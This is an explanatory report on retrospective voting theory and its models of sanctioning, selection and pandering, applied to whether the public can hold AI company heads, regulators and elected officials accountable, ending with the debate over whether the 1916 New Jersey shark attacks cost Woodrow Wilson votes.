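# Retrospective voting and whether the public can judge those who govern AI

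## What retrospective voting is and who governs AI

Retrospective voting means voting for or against incumbents, the people or parties now in office, based on results during their time in office rather than their promises. Someone who votes to re-elect a president because wages rose, or votes against a mayor because the buses stopped running, is voting retrospectively. Political scientists have found the pattern around the world. Most of their studies look at the economy, but voters also judge governments on how they fought wars and how well they prepared for natural disasters, as Hart and Matthews note in *Quality Control*, a short book of experiments on the subject.

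The public could in principle judge the people who make decisions about artificial intelligence in the same way. Voters would look at what happened to jobs, prices or safety while those people were in charge, and then keep or remove them.

In *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote that popular government comes down to supporting those in power when things go well and their opponents when things seem to go badly. Campbell, Dettrey and Yin, in *The Theory of Conditional Retrospective Voting*, count this among the earliest statements of retrospective voting theory. The political scientist V. O. Key Jr. gave the theory its classic form in *The Responsible Electorate* (1966), a study of people who switched their votes between elections. Key saw the electorate as an "appraiser of past events, past performance, and past actions" (quoted in Wattier, *Retrospective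 Voting in Presidential Primaries*). On this view, voters influence the future only by approving or disapproving of what has already happened.

Morris Fiorina, in *Retrospective Voting in American National Elections* (1981), explained how little voters need to know to vote retrospectively. They have one fairly hard piece of data: "they know what life has been like during the incumbent's administration." They don't need to know what the government's economic or foreign policies were, only to work out whether they are better or worse off. Bartels (2007), in *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability*, describes these modest demands on voters as one of the theory's main attractions.

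Retrospective voting is attractive because it requires less of voters than prospective voting, in which people compare what the candidates plan to do. Prospective voters have to know the plans, understand them and guess at their effects, and most voters follow politics only loosely. Retrospective voters only have to decide whether those in office have done a reasonably good job. This attraction is, if anything, stronger with AI, because very few people can assess a rule about how companies must test a new AI model before release, but anyone can tell that they have lost a job.

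Fiorina also pointed out that voters might look at the past for two different reasons. Key's voters care about results and reward or punish the governing party for them. The economist Anthony Downs had described voters who use the past as an easy way to predict what a party will do, since its record is a better guide to its next term than its speeches are. Fiorina's own analysis of American voters came out closer to Downs. Expectations about the future strongly influenced their votes, but they based those expectations on their judgments of the past.

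### From an outcome to a removal

For votes of this kind to control anybody, quite a lot has to happen between the event and the change in behavior:

1. An outcome occurs.
2. People notice it.
3. They separate luck from performance. Luck is the part of the outcome that the incumbent did not cause and could not have changed.
4. They assign blame or credit. Political scientists call this attribution: deciding who or what caused an outcome.
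5. Someone loses office.
6. The next office-holder behaves differently, in anticipation of the same fate.

Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, whose 2013 review Moffett summarizes, divide the process slightly differently, into observation, evaluation, attribution and manifestation (the point at which a judgment becomes a vote). The longer list includes a separate step for luck and continues past election day, because the process is meant to affect whoever holds the office next. The general term for this kind of control is removal-based accountability, in which people with power behave better because they could lose their position or because a predecessor did. The political scientist William Riker thought the power to remove officials was the main thing elections give the public.

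Fiorina's voter notices how life has gone and then votes, without considering luck or blame. Mark Peffley raised this problem in *The voter as juror* (1984). Key's theory assumes that voters hold the party in power responsible for every kind of economic fluctuation, but Peffley read the survey research as showing that many do not. He proposed treating voters as amateur jurors who use rules of thumb to decide who is responsible before they decide whom to punish. Someone who believes the government had no part in a recession learns nothing from it about the government's competence. So voters either work out who is responsible, which takes away some of the theory's easy appeal, or skip that step and risk punishing the wrong people.

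### The people who govern AI

In this report, "AI governors" are the people whose decisions shape AI's effects on the public. Some of them hold no public office.

- **Company heads** run the firms that build and sell AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A board of directors can dismiss them, although a founder who holds most of the voting shares can usually replace the board first.
- **Regulators** write and enforce the rules for AI, or for things that AI companies depend on, such as electricity. The president, governor or minister who appointed them can often dismiss them, though the law may demand a good reason.
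- **Elected officials** pass the laws, set the policy and appoint the regulators. Voters can remove them at the next election.

Ordinary voters appear only in the last of these entries. To remove a chief executive or a regulator, the public mostly has to work through somebody else.

*The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes two forms of accountability. In both, somebody owes an account to somebody else, for something, by some standard. In what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls agent accountability, a person hands over a task and then checks how well it was done, as an employer does with an employee. Forensic accountability concerns who caused a harm and who should answer for it, whether or not the victim ever hired them. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorize it and hardly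 at all to the people who live with its decisions. The head of an AI company can be in much the same position. The board may be satisfied even when the company's decisions harm people outside it, who have no vote on the board.

Lechterman adds that many parties usually contribute to an AI system, so even a determined investigator may struggle to say whose decision led to a given harm. People also disagree about the standards for AI. Lechterman argues that formal accountability can check well whether someone kept to an accepted principle, but cannot settle what the principle should be. Retrospective voting has an advantage here because voters can each apply their own standard without first agreeing on one, but it does not help them identify whose decision led to a harm.

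### One electricity bill

Suppose a household in an American state sees its monthly electricity bill rise from $135 to $162. What would it have to know to hold somebody responsible in the coming election?

Even the outcome is less clear than it looks. At 900 kilowatt-hours a month, a price rise from 15 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour would produce that increase, but so would a cold month in which the household used 1,080 kilowatt-hours at the old price. Until someone in the household checks the price per unit, the increase may be due only to the weather, with no one to blame.

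The bill should be easy to notice because it comes every month, but a governor's term contains 48 of them, along with news reports and neighbors' complaints. Hart and Matthews, who use grocery prices as their example, point out that voters have to combine scattered information into one impression of the whole term and then decide whether that impression is good or bad. Voters can't tell from the bill alone whether 18 cents is a lot.

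Voters may also forget most of the term. Bartels studied the 14 US presidential elections from 1952 to 2004 and compared income growth with the vote margin of the president's party. Each percentage point of growth in the election year was associated with 3.6 more points of margin, compared with only about 1.4 for each point of total growth over the second, third and fourth years. When Bartels estimated each year's effect separately, he detected none for the second year. Fourteen elections are not many, and the estimate for the third year is imprecise, but other researchers have also found that recent conditions count for much more than earlier ones. A household that voted this way would forgive a governor whose early decisions raised its bill by half, as long as the bill had stopped rising by election year.

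If the price per unit did rise, the household has to separate luck from performance. Natural gas may have become more expensive on world markets, or a storm may have wrecked the power lines. New data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI systems, may also have increased demand. (How much they add to household bills varies from place to place and has to be measured.) That extra demand is a result of policy for a governor who offered tax breaks to attract a data center, but mostly bad luck for the governor of a neighboring state on the same grid.

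Scholars also find this step hard, though they have far more data than any household. Hart and Matthews explain that researchers who study real elections typically cannot separate an incumbent's contribution from outside forces, because good and bad times are not assigned to politicians at random. They therefore ran a controlled experiment in which participants played factory managers. Participants watched a new worker's output for 16 weeks, earned cash bonuses based on how much their workers produced, and then chose whether to extend the worker's contract or hire a replacement about whom they knew less. In some versions, co-workers' output obscured the worker's own. The design is deliberately unrealistic, and a voter's task is harder in almost every respect. For example, households get no record of the governor's output. Scholars disagree about what voters do when they cannot tell who is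 responsible. Achen and Bartels (2004) argue in *Blind Retrospection* that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and even shark attacks.

The household then has to work out whom to blame. The utility asked for the higher rate, and a state commission approved it. The governor probably appointed the commissioners, and the legislature may have written the tax breaks. Federal officials regulate the wholesale market in which the utility buys power. A company head decided to build a data center in this region. To assign blame properly, the household would have to know what each of these people decided and what the bill would have been if they had decided otherwise.

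The public may decide that the governor is responsible, but it can act on that judgment only if the governor is on the ballot and there is someone else it can bear to vote for. Wattier's exit polls from presidential primaries show how much the alternative matters. In three Republican primaries in 1976, about 95 percent of voters who disapproved of President Gerald Ford's performance voted for his challenger, Ronald Reagan. In the 1980 Florida Democratic primary, only 63 percent of those who disapproved of President Jimmy Carter voted for Edward Kennedy. Kennedy won 92 percent of the liberals in that group but only 29 percent of the conservatives, many of whom voted for Carter because the other choice was a northern liberal.

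The governor may also be retiring. Campbell and colleagues found that voters' judgments of a president's record matter significantly more when that president is running than when another candidate from the same party is. The party keeps some of the responsibility after a president leaves, but the president's personal share doesn't pass to the next candidate. Helmut Norpoth, whose work they cite, studied elections back to 1872 and found that the economy was related to the vote in the 22 with a sitting president on the ballot, but not in the 10 without one. A governor in a final term can therefore make a decision that raises bills for years, and a successor who had no part in it will get a reduced share of the blame.

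Finally, a new governor has to work out why the predecessor lost. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so the governor must guess whether it was electricity, schools or a scandal. Even a governor who guesses right may learn the wrong lesson. The political scientist Edward Tufte warned in 1978 that short-sighted voters would get short-sighted policies, with visible benefits now and hidden costs later. For example, a governor could push for a rate freeze in an election year and let the utility recover the money afterward. It is uncertain whether politicians do this as a rule. Tufte documented Richard Nixon's efforts in 1972, including the timing of increases in Social Security benefits, but Bartels reports that later research on policies timed to elections has produced less clear results.

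An electricity bill is one of the easier cases for voters to judge, because the bill states the amount and the commission that approved the rate did so on the public record. A person who loses a job after an employer adopts AI, or whose data leaks after an AI system misbehaves, usually has much less information, and voters may be unable to remove some of the people responsible. How much control does retrospective voting still give the public when nobody can trace outcomes to their causes?

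## How the threat of removal is supposed to control officials

Even if voters can't trace an outcome to its causes, officials may behave better because they could lose their jobs after a bad outcome. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of this threat to find out when it works and how much it can achieve.

The models concern agent accountability, in which one party acts for another that can punish or reward it. Fearon (2012), in the 1999 chapter *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, counts both politicians and chief executives as such agents. The same models therefore apply to the head of an AI company, with the board as the judge.

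Removal could help the public in two ways. The threat of removal could make incumbents work harder or behave better, which is called sanctioning and can work even if all politicians are equally able. The public could also use past results to keep able incumbents and replace poor ones. This is called selection, and it can work even if no politician responds to threats.

### Sanctioning

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumes that all citizens have the same income and tastes, so they agree on how much the government should spend. The officeholder wants to spend more, because a bigger budget makes it easier to overpay contractors, who return some of the money as campaign contributions, legal business or the promise of a job. If re-election doesn't depend on conduct, the officeholder spends more than citizens want.

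Citizens can respond by setting a spending limit and voting out anyone who exceeds it. The official can then take as much as possible now and lose office, or hold back and get another term. If the limit is too strict, the official will take the money and leave, so citizens do best with the strictest limit that still makes holding back worthwhile.

Suppose an official could skim up to $100,000 a year, would earn the same salary outside politics, serves four-year terms and discounts future income at 5 percent a year. By Barro's formula, voters have to tolerate about $18,000 of skimming a year to keep the official from taking the full amount. With two-year terms the figure falls to about $10,000, because the reward for holding back arrives sooner, and with six-year terms it rises to about $26,000. Under four-year terms, paying the official $10,000 a year more than the outside salary would reduce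 the skimming by about $8,000, because the official would have more to lose. Barro concluded that elections give the public only partial control, even when plenty of rivals want the job.

An official in a final term doesn't face re-election, and so skims the full $100,000. Barro suggested that a pension conditional on good conduct could help, or that parties could reward retiring officials with later appointments. If everyone knows which term is the last, the problem can also spread to earlier terms. Voters have no reason to elect anyone to the last term, so the term before it becomes the last, and so on back to the first.

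Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, avoided this problem by assuming that the contest for office never ends, as may be true for political parties. Ferejohn also dropped the assumption that voters can see what the official does. In this model, the official learns how favorable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, effort multiplied by conditions. They can't distinguish a lazy official in good times from a diligent one in bad times, so they set a minimum result and reelect any official who achieves it.

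Voters can easily set the bar too high or too low. Suppose performance is effort multiplied by conditions, conditions are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the official will make at most 1 unit of effort to keep the office. If the bar is 0.5 and conditions are 0.8, the official needs an effort of about 0.63 and makes it. If conditions are 0.4, the effort needed is 1.25, so the official does nothing and accepts defeat. The official makes the effort in half of all terms, so voters get 0.25 on average. If they raise the bar to 0.9, the official tries only when conditions are in the best tenth, and the average falls to 0.09. A bar of 0.1 also gives voters 0.09, because the official clears it in 90% of terms but does only enough to deliver 0.1.

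Voters do best in this model with the bar at 0.5, although incumbents then lose half the time, often because of conditions they did not create. The official never does more than the minimum needed to clear the bar, so good conditions mostly benefit the official, who can work less. The model underestimates incumbents' chances, at least for American presidents. In *Democracy for Realists*, Achen and Bartels (2016) find the same one-half chance of re-election in their own version of the model, but note that presidents who sought re-election have won about two-thirds of the time. They add that the model can produce the higher figure if voters also perceive differences in competence.

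Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that voters can get more effort early on by lowering the standard for reelection over time, since the prospect of easier terms later makes the office more valuable now. Their comment, *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, corrects Ferejohn's paper of the same title, which had treated a constant standard as the best one.

Ferejohn also found that control is weaker when the loser can expect to return soon. In a two-party system, the defeated party returns to office as soon as its rival fails, so defeat is a smaller penalty than it would be if many parties were competing. Challengers matter in this model only because voters can replace the incumbent with one of them. Their promises make no difference, since all politicians are alike and would behave the same way in office.

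### Selection

Politicians do differ, and voters may care more about choosing a good one than about deterring a bad one. According to Achen and Bartels, if an incumbent's ability stays constant, voters should average the results from the whole time in office, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If ability changes, recent results deserve more weight. Bartels found that American voters respond mainly to the election year. They could be right to do so if ability changed very quickly, but otherwise they are ignoring useful evidence.

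Selection also depends on past results predicting future ones. Achen and Bartels were struck that, as far as they knew, nobody had systematically tested this before them.

### A model with ability, effort and luck

One small model can include both purposes. Let an incumbent's result be

y = ability + effort + luck

Ability stays with the incumbent from one term to the next, but luck does not. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. Below, "spread" means standard deviation, and "var" means variance, which is the spread squared. The voter sees only y.

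The voter expects some level of effort and subtracts it from y. If the expectation is right, what remains is ability plus luck. The share of this remainder that the voter should credit to ability is

var(ability) / (var(ability) + var(luck))

If ability and luck each have a spread of 1, the share is one half, so a result 2 points above expectations suggests an ability of about 1. An untried challenger has an expected ability of zero, so the voter gains by keeping the incumbent whenever the incumbent's estimated ability is above zero, which happens whenever y is above the expected effort. A wider spread of luck makes the voter less certain of the incumbent's ability but does not change the rule.

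Now consider the incumbent's decision. Ability plus luck also follows a bell curve, whose spread is the square root of the two variances added together. A little more effort helps only if the result would otherwise have fallen just short, and the chance of that depends on the height of the curve at its center. The gain in the chance of re-election from one more small unit of effort is

0.399 / sqrt(var(ability) + var(luck))

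The incumbent works harder until the burden of a little more effort equals the resulting increase in the chance of keeping office, multiplied by the value of the office. The voter correctly predicts this effort, so it doesn't mislead the voter about the incumbent's ability. The incumbent must still work that hard, because the voter would take a weaker result as a sign of low ability.

The last quantity is the chance that the voter keeps an incumbent of above-average ability. Let r be the correlation between ability and the result, which equals the spread of ability divided by the spread of ability plus luck. For two normal variables with this correlation, the chance that both are above average is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Since half of all incumbents are above average, dividing by one half gives

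1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The table keeps the spread of ability at 1 and increases the spread of luck.

| Spread of luck | Share of a surprise to credit to ability | Chance of keeping an above-average incumbent | Gain from a little more effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1% | 53% | 0.04 |

A coin toss would keep 50 percent of the above-average incumbents. When luck has ten times the spread of ability, elections keep only 53 percent of them, and the incentive to work is about a seventh of its value in the first row. Achen and Bartels also find that effort falls toward zero as luck grows. A governor's record on jobs lost to AI probably belongs near the bottom of the table, because national and global forces affect employment far more than one governor can. The table also assumes that luck varies smoothly, which is not true of rare accidents.

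Luck weakens the threat of removal only when voters can't see it. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg describe a model in which voters observe how severe a disaster was. If the disaster reduces results by one unit, a rational voter lowers the standard for re-election by one unit, and the incumbent's chance of re-election stays the same. Voters can also remove some of the effect of shared luck by comparing an incumbent with others in the same conditions.

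Voters can also reduce the effect of luck by using more evidence. Suppose luck has a spread of 3 in each year of a four-year term and is independent from year to year. A voter who looks only at the final year keeps 60 percent of above-average incumbents. A voter who averages all four years cuts that spread to 1.5 and keeps 69 percent. Judging only the final year also gives the incumbent no reason to work during the first three.

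### One vote for two purposes

Voters use a single vote both to select officials and to sanction them, and these aims can conflict. Elections can also become much better at selecting officials without making them work harder. The table's middle row has an ability spread of 1 and a luck spread of 3. Swapping the two values leaves the total spread unchanged, so the incentive to work stays at 0.13, but voters keep 90 percent of above-average incumbents instead of 60 percent.

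Punishing poor effort can conflict with choosing the best candidate. By election day the incumbent's effort is in the past, so a voter who wants the best results next term should pick the candidate who will do better, even if this means rewarding someone who was lazy. Achen and Bartels report Fearon's conclusion that any relevant difference between politicians gives voters a reason to focus entirely on choosing the best one. In practice, voters in the model are then only selecting, and officials have a reason to work only because good results make them look able.

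Suppose the voter expected an effort of 1 and the result was 0.8. The incumbent looks slightly below average in ability and should lose. Then a newspaper proves that the incumbent's effort was only 0.5. The result was 0.3 above what that effort would explain, so the incumbent now looks more able than the average challenger. If both would put in the same effort next term, the voter should keep the incumbent, whereas a voter who wanted to punish laziness would be even more determined to remove them.

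Whether removal can both discipline officials and select better ones depends on what kind of difference voters are looking for. If some politicians are simply more conscientious than others, evidence of laziness reveals the wrong kind of person, and removal serves both purposes. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study voters who face "good" politicians, who always make an effort, and opportunists, who may not. They find that good long-run results are always possible, but for reasons that vary with conditions. Where conditions favor incentives, opportunists may keep working indefinitely, though some laziness may also persist. Where conditions are less favorable, the threat of removal never fully disciplines opportunists, and good results come mostly from selecting good politicians.

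It matters whether the people who govern AI differ mainly in skill or in how much they care about the public. Voters who look only to the future may tolerate a regulator who ignores safety tests if that regulator is otherwise the most competent candidate.

### Riker's defense of capricious elections

William Riker argued that elections do not need to do any of this very well. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he used the mathematics of voting to attack the idea that elections reveal what the people want. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about data centers. The first prefers a ban, then a tax, then no restrictions. The second prefers a tax, then no restrictions, then a ban. The third prefers no restrictions, then a ban, then a tax. One majority then prefers a ban to a tax, another prefers a tax to no restrictions, and a third prefers no restrictions to a ban. The winner depends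 on the voting procedure and on who controls the agenda, so nobody can call it the will of the people.

Riker thought that democracy survives this because voters can still remove officials, a power he called "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He considered this veto enough to protect liberty, since officials who might lose the next election have a reason not to offend too many people.

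In the model, Riker's veto can work if it is somewhat random, but not if it is completely random. If voters removed incumbents by tossing a coin, above-average incumbents would survive exactly as often as poor ones, and officials would have no incentive to make more effort because it would not improve their chance of re-election. When removal is only partly random, effort raises that chance by 0.04 even in the table's bottom row, which could be enough to influence an official who values the office very highly.

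In *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986), Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn objected that if voting results are as arbitrary as Riker believed, so is the removal of an official. Officials who expect to win or lose regardless of their conduct have no reason to behave well. Riker can't use the instability of voting to reject the will of the people and then assume that the voters' veto is immune to it.

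Ferejohn's 1986 model shows how divided voters can lose control of an official. Each voter demands a share of what the government produces and votes for the incumbent only after receiving it. The incumbent needs only a bare majority, so he satisfies the voters who demand the least and gives everyone else nothing. Those left out would have done better by asking for less, which leads the others to lower their demands too. The only stable result is that everyone asks for nothing and the official makes no effort. Ferejohn expected similar results wherever voters are so divided that no option can beat all the others, which is the situation Riker described.

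According to Ferejohn, voters can regain control by judging the incumbent on a measure of how everyone is doing rather than on what they themselves receive. Political scientists call this sociotropic voting. Voters still have to agree on the measure, and candidates will try to tempt groups of them away from it. For AI, that could mean judging a governor by total employment in the state, even if one town gains a data center and another loses its call center.

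A defender of Riker can reply that even random removal has some value because it limits how long anyone holds power. If every election were a coin toss, only one official in 16 would win four re-elections in a row. An official who stays in power for decades has time to fill the courts and agencies with allies and to change the election rules, and random removal would usually prevent such long tenures. This protects against entrenchment but does not make officials behave better while they are in power.

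Random removal can make officials behave worse. In Barro's example, an official could skim $100,000 a year, and voters had to allow $18,000. If half of the officials who respect that limit lose anyway through bad luck, holding back is worth only half as much to them, and voters have to tolerate about $59,000. If re-election has nothing to do with conduct, the official takes the full $100,000.

### Pandering

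In the account so far, more effort by officials has always been good for the public. But an official who wants to stay in office may choose whatever looks right to voters. Political scientists call this pandering when the official has reason to think the popular choice is wrong.

Achen and Bartels summarize a model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts (2001) in which an official must choose between two policies and has private information about which is better. Voters have their own opinion and may or may not learn the truth before the next election. Officials pander, choosing the policy voters favor against their own judgment, when the truth is unlikely to come out in time and the challenger is strong enough to worry them. Officials whose information is good but imperfect are tempted to do this, but those who know for certain which policy is better never gain by it.

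A cruder version of the model, in which voters trust their own opinion until events correct it, shows how strongly officials can be tempted to follow public opinion against expert advice. Suppose a governor must decide whether hospitals may use a new AI system to choose which patients to treat first. Voters want the system, but the governor's experts think there is an 80 percent chance that it will do more harm than good. There is a 30 percent chance that the truth will be clear by election day. If the governor blocks the system, voters will approve only if the truth comes out and the experts were right, which has a 24 percent chance of happening. If the governor allows it, the chance of approval is 76 percent. If the truth instead had a 90 percent chance of coming out by election day, the chance of approval would be 72 percent for blocking the system and 28 percent for allowing it.

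Achen and Bartels point out that Canes-Wrone and colleagues unrealistically assume that voters can tell whether a policy was right after seeing only that policy tried. If the governor blocks the AI system, the state's hospitals never use it, and voters may never learn what harm the decision prevented. The model also allows what Canes-Wrone and colleagues call "fake leadership", in which an official chooses an unpopular and probably bad policy, hoping voters will assume the official knows something they don't.

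Unelected regulators can also follow mistaken public opinion. Achen and Bartels report that staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency found little correlation between public and expert rankings of environmental threats. In 1987 the agency's policy office noted that the public's misperceptions seemed to be distorting its priorities. An AI regulator could have the same problem if the risks that worry people most are not the most serious ones.

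Longer terms might reduce pandering by giving the truth more time to come out. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in the *Federalist Papers*. Achen and Bartels support the argument with data on American mayors in the 1950s and 1960s, when cities were deciding whether to add fluoride to drinking water and many residents had unfounded fears about it. Mayors with longer terms were much more likely to support fluoridation. The evidence is suggestive, but only 11 of the 140 cases involved one-year terms, and cities that gave their mayors long terms may have differed in other ways.

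In Barro's model, long terms have the opposite effect because they let the official skim more. The best term length therefore depends on whether the public has more to fear from self-serving officials or from officials who follow a mistaken majority.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole ask when the public should make decisions itself, when it should leave them to officials who face re-election, and when to officials who don't. Re-election lets the public screen and discipline officials, but it can lead them to pander and to give too little weight to minorities' welfare. In AI policy, the risk to minorities matters most when the benefits go to a majority and the harms fall on a small group, such as people whom a flawed system wrongly accuses of fraud. An official who depends on the majority's votes has little electoral reason to protect that group.

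## Shark attacks, droughts and football games: the evidence that voters punish bad luck

The voters in these models account for luck about as well as anyone could, because they know how much it varies and weigh an official's results accordingly. Achen and Bartels doubt that real voters do this. They use the term "blind retrospection" for punishing incumbents for hardship whether or not the incumbents contributed to it.

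An ordinary recession is a poor test of whether voters punish bad luck, because it can reflect both bad luck and bad policy. Researchers have instead looked for events that no official could have caused. Achen and Bartels studied shark attacks, droughts and an influenza epidemic. The economist Andrew Healy and the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Cecilia Mo studied college football games, which don't cost most voters any money. Critics have focused on the shark and football studies and said less about the droughts.

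### New Jersey, 1916

In the first two weeks of July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey. Two were swimming off the beach resorts of Beach Haven and Spring Lake, and two were in a creek at Matawan, which is not a beach town. Few people had expected the attacks. A *New York Times* editorial of August 1915, quoted in National Geographic's *2 weeks, 4 deaths, and the start of America's fear of sharks* (2015), had called it "apparently untrue" that sharks were dangerous in that part of the world.

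Hotels and guest houses from Cape May to Spring Lake were on average 75 percent empty in the second week of July, according to *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, Achen and Bartels's (2018) reply to their critics. Wildwood offered $1,000 for killing a man-eating shark, and a local congressman introduced a bill to spend $5,000 on exterminating sharks. President Woodrow Wilson, who was running for re-election that November, was in the area with senior members of his administration, and people blamed him for not solving the problem.

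Achen and Bartels asked whether the Jersey Shore then turned against Wilson. They compared four counties that depended on beach tourism (Atlantic, Cape May, Monmouth and Ocean) with the rest of the state. Because the shore might always have voted differently, they used each county's vote for Wilson in 1912 to predict its vote in 1916. The 1912 election had three main candidates because the Republicans had split between William Howard Taft and Theodore Roosevelt. In New Jersey, Wilson's share of that three-way vote happened to be almost the same as his share of the two-way vote in 1916, which made it a convenient baseline.

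They also adjusted for four "machine counties" near New York City, where party bosses and large immigrant populations might have affected the vote for other reasons. They left out one of these, Essex County, because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912. In the remaining 20 counties, Wilson did about 3 points worse on the shore than predicted. By the usual statistical calculation, a gap that large would arise less than once in 100 times if the attacks had no effect.

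They then looked more closely at Ocean County, where the beach towns stand on two thin strips of sand within about five miles of mainland towns. Wilson's vote share fell by 8.2 points in the beach towns and rose by 0.2 points in the nearby mainland towns. But the beach towns had only some 311 to 349 voters, so the fall amounts to fewer than 30 votes.

### Four challenges to the shark result

Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, first looked beyond New Jersey. They gathered data on the 97 fatal shark attacks recorded in the United States from 1872 to 2012 and county results for every presidential election in that period. They checked whether the president's party lost ground in counties with an attack, compared with other counties in the same state. It lost half a point on average, with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the true effect could easily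 be zero.

They tried ten versions of this test. Some counted only attacks in an election year, and others treated every coastal county in the state as affected. Six of the estimates were negative and four were positive, and all were smaller than one percentage point. One was statistically significant, meaning that a result so large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. But ten independent tests would produce at least one such result 40 percent of the time even if sharks never influenced a vote. In the 11 cases where, as in 1916, an attack came in the election year and the president was running again, the estimates were slightly positive.

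Because New Jersey might have been different, Fowler and Hall went back to the original counties and towns and varied the choices that Achen and Bartels made. The table shows the resulting estimates. In the rows on towns, each row adds a change to the ones above it, except that the last row also brings back some towns that earlier rows left out.

| Analysis | Estimated change in Wilson's vote, in points | Significant at 5 percent? |
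|---|---|---|
| Counties, original choices | −3.2 | Yes |
| Essex County included | −3.4 | Yes |
| Only the two counties with attacks treated as affected | −2.8 | No |
| All coastal counties treated as affected | −2.1 | No |
| No adjustment for machine counties | −2.3 | No |
| Machine counties taken from a list for the 1960s | −2.1 | No |
| Ocean County towns, original choices | −12.8 | Yes |
| Seaside Park included | −5.6 | No |
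| Towns whose boundaries changed left out | −2.9 | No |
| Towns in all four beach counties | +0.4 | No |

The 12.8-point loss in the table comes from Fowler and Hall's reconstruction of the town analysis in Achen and Bartels's 2016 book. It is larger than the 8.2-point fall in the beach towns, and Achen and Bartels put the loss at about 10 points in their reply.

Fowler and Hall ran the county analysis with all 396 combinations of choices to show that they had not picked the most damaging alternatives. The estimated loss was smaller than the original in 91 percent of them and not significant in 74 percent. Among 1,678 versions of the town analysis, only 23 gave a significant loss for Wilson. They also noted that Wilson gained ground in the two Matawan municipalities, where two of the four victims had died.

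Their remaining objection is to the claim that chance would produce such a result less than once in 100 times. That figure is valid only if each county is a separate piece of evidence. But neighboring counties often move together, because a change in fishing, shipping or tourism affects the whole coast. Four shore counties that swing against a president may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than four.

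Fowler and Hall measured how much this matters with a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the supposed cause was absent and counts how often it finds an effect anyway. They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 cases, each a state in one election, with no fatal shark attack in that election cycle or the previous one. The gap was at least as large as New Jersey's in 32 percent of cases and statistically significant in 27 percent. A trustworthy method would have found a significant gap in about 5 percent.

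### Was 1916 a special case?

Achen and Bartels answered that Fowler and Hall had misunderstood their claim, which was never that shark attacks in general influence presidential elections. In their view, the attacks of 1916 mattered because business collapsed and people blamed the president, and they suspected that very few of the other 96 attacks met either condition.

They also argued that the important question is how many elections bad luck affects, which can be many even if few unlucky events change any votes. Suppose 200 unlucky local events happen before each election and only one in 100 loses the incumbent any votes. A researcher who studied the events one at a time would find no effect from 99 percent of them, yet voters would punish the incumbent for bad luck about twice per election.

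This is a fair point, but it means the shark evidence supports a much narrower claim. Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, quotes Fowler and Hall's answer in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water* (2019). They welcomed what they called a new consensus that voters do not blame incumbents for about 99 percent of recorded shark attacks. Many readers had taken the original claim to be far more general. If New Jersey is a rare exception among many attacks that had no effect on votes, the evidence from New Jersey has to be strong by itself, because no other shark attack can support it.

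Achen and Bartels accused critics of their county results of ignoring history. For example, counting every coastal county as a beach county brings in Hudson County, whose waterfront consisted of docks and warehouses, and the 1960s list of political machines is half a century too late. When Achen and Bartels allowed for immigrants and city politics in other ways, Wilson's estimated loss stayed between 2.8 and 3.7 points. They noted that even the alternatives they considered absurd gave losses of 2 to 3 points, and that these stopped being statistically significant largely because the models fitted the data badly.

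They were right about this, since all six county estimates in the table are negative and close to the original. The choice of counties and controls therefore matters less than how much voting in the shore and inland counties would have diverged without the shark attacks.

The argument over the towns was mainly about whether to include Seaside Park, a small beach borough. Achen and Bartels had left it out because they thought it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall checked the official boundaries and found that it had not. The new borough next door, Seaside Heights, took its land from two other townships.

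Achen and Bartels then went through the election records and concluded that the few dozen residents of what became Seaside Heights must have voted in Seaside Park, even though they legally belonged to Berkeley Township. The township's only polling place in 1912 was on the mainland, more than 11 miles away by two trains, and the first road bridge in the area did not open until 1914. The residents' children already went to school in Seaside Park. When Seaside Heights became a borough in 1913, the number of votes in Seaside Park dropped and the Democratic share there rose by 10 points, as it would if a group of mostly Republican voters had left.

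This is good research, and it makes the case for leaving out Seaside Park more convincing than the boundary records suggest. But it restores only the result for Ocean County. Fowler and Hall found no sign of a loss in beach towns across all four shore counties, using 67 towns instead of 14. Achen and Bartels questioned the classification of those towns, declined to judge the result without more detail, and did not produce a corrected analysis of the other three counties.

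Achen and Bartels's answer to the placebo tests is the least persuasive part of their reply. They pointed out that Texas counties on the Gulf of Mexico naturally differ from inland ones, and that finding other causes elsewhere does not prove that sharks had no effect in New Jersey. They said Fowler and Hall should have named the other cause. Gelman considered this a statistical misunderstanding. The placebo tests measure how often the vote in coastal and inland counties diverges for any reason, so they can show that a 3-point gap is common without identifying its cause. Gelman added that Achen and Bartels had the burden of proof because their claim was the surprising one.

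The 32 percent figure probably overstates the doubt a little, because it includes gaps in both directions, whereas Achen and Bartels predicted a loss for the president's party. If gaps were equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a loss that large about 16 percent of the time. Texas may also be a poor guide to New Jersey, where the shore and the rest of the state are closer together. Even so, the right figure is probably many times higher than 1 percent.

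The two sides also disagreed about whether the unusual year was 1916 or 1912. Because the method measures the change between the two elections, an unusually good result for Wilson on the shore in 1912 would look like a bad one in 1916. Gelman quotes Fowler and Hall as saying that a graph of earlier and later elections suggested that 1912 was the unusual year. Achen and Bartels replied that 1912 no longer stands out once larger counties get more weight.

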